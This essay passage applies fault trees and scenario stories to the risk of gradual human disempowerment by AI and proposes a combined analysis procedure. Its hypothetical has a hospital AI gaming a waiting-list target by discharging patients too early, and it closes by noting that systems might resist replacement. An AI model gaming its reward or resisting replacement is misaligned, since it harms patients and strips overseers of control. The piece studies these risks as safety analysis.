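Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing the revenue from AI and using some of it to subsidise human participation in important sectors. The tax could act on the common factor itself, which concerns cost as well as ability. If it made AI more expensive than people for some kinds of work, employers would have a reason to keep people in those jobs. The subsidy is less convincing, since an employer who keeps workers only because the government pays for them could manage without them, so a strike would have little effect. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, and say nobody has a concrete,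 plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

### Who could act, when and at what cost?

An importance measure ranks causes but doesn't show who could remove them, by when or at what cost. Engineers can add the cost. Stamatelatos and colleagues describe ranking path sets by the cost of securing them, and report that some industries have used importance measures to cut spending by as much as 40% without increasing the risk. Although an engineer can look up the cost of a valve, nobody has a comparable figure for keeping the courts independent of AI.

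Stories do better, at least in outline, at showing who must act, roughly when, and what they would lose by acting alone. In Christiano's 2021 story, there is a period when people still understand the automated economy well enough to shut it down while experts work out what it is doing. Any country that did this alone would become militarily irrelevant, so the United States would need China to do the same.

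The timing of an intervention matters because the opportunity might be short. In the comments on the first story, Christiano wrote that the period when people could still have avoided disaster might seem quite brief to an onlooker. The researcher Rohin Shah, commenting on Clarke's post, thought this period would probably end while AI systems were still replacing individual workers, before they replaced whole institutions. If he is right, a government that waits for the first fully automated ministry will act too late.

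Someone writing a story to explain a disaster has to make every rescue attempt fail, even if some would have worked in reality. Christiano thought people were more likely to solve the problem well enough to avoid a catastrophe than to fail. Shulman doubted that the slow decline would be stable, arguing that people with fairly trustworthy AI would use it to build more trustworthy AI and to undo harms such as manipulation on social media.

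A second story could test this by starting from the same events and letting one rescue succeed. The writer would have to explain how the reformers recognised trustworthy AI when every indicator looked good. If that proved the hardest part to write, developing better ways to check AI systems would be a sensible first step.

### Using both methods together

Each method makes up for a weakness in the other, which suggests a combined procedure:

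1. Agree on a top event, with a date and a clear test for whether it has happened.
2. Ask several people to write separate stories of how it came about, before they talk to one another.
3. Draw a fault tree from the stories, treating each one as a cut set, and look for other causes that could fill each step.
4. Write new stories for the branches that no story has covered, and add any events they reveal.
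5. Find the path sets and the most important causes, then write stories in which particular people try to remove them.

The stories come first because looking for gaps in a list is easier than starting with an empty page. At the Savannah River Site, systematic reviews added many risks that earlier pre-mortems had not recorded, which gives some support for this order. Nobody knows whether the whole procedure would work for a slow social outcome, but a trial using the decline of trade unions could have one team try it.

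The published stories are not independent, so their agreement is weak evidence. Kulveit and colleagues cite Christiano, who wrote that the 2021 story resembled Critch's and had grown out of a community that had been refining such stories together. It would be better to collect stories from people who have never read any of these.

Comparing independent lists also helps estimate how many causes are missing from both. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. Suppose one team lists 12 causes and another lists 10, with 6 in common. The estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. The teams have found 16 different causes, so about 4 are missing. If both teams had read the same story and therefore had 8 causes in common, the estimate would fall to 15, and only 1 would seem to be missing. Even the first estimate is probably too low,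 because both teams will tend to miss the causes that are hardest to imagine.

The tree for Christiano's story shows how an empty branch can lead to a new idea. One of its cut sets is {targets, gap, lobbying, dependence}, in which no state falls behind, nobody doubts the problem and no AI system resists. In a story that fits this set, a country's hospitals might reward an AI system for short waiting lists. The system learns to send patients home too early, and similar problems appear in the courts and the civil service. Everyone agrees this has to stop, but the companies that supply the systems persuade parliament to postpone a new law for fifteen years. By then the medical schools have closed and the last experienced judges and officials have retired.

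That story suggests keeping enough medical and law schools open to train replacements, an intervention that is easy to overlook in Christiano's story. One government could do this without a treaty and without slowing down AI. It would block only the routes that depend on lost skills, so somebody would still have to make sure that the systems could not resist being replaced.
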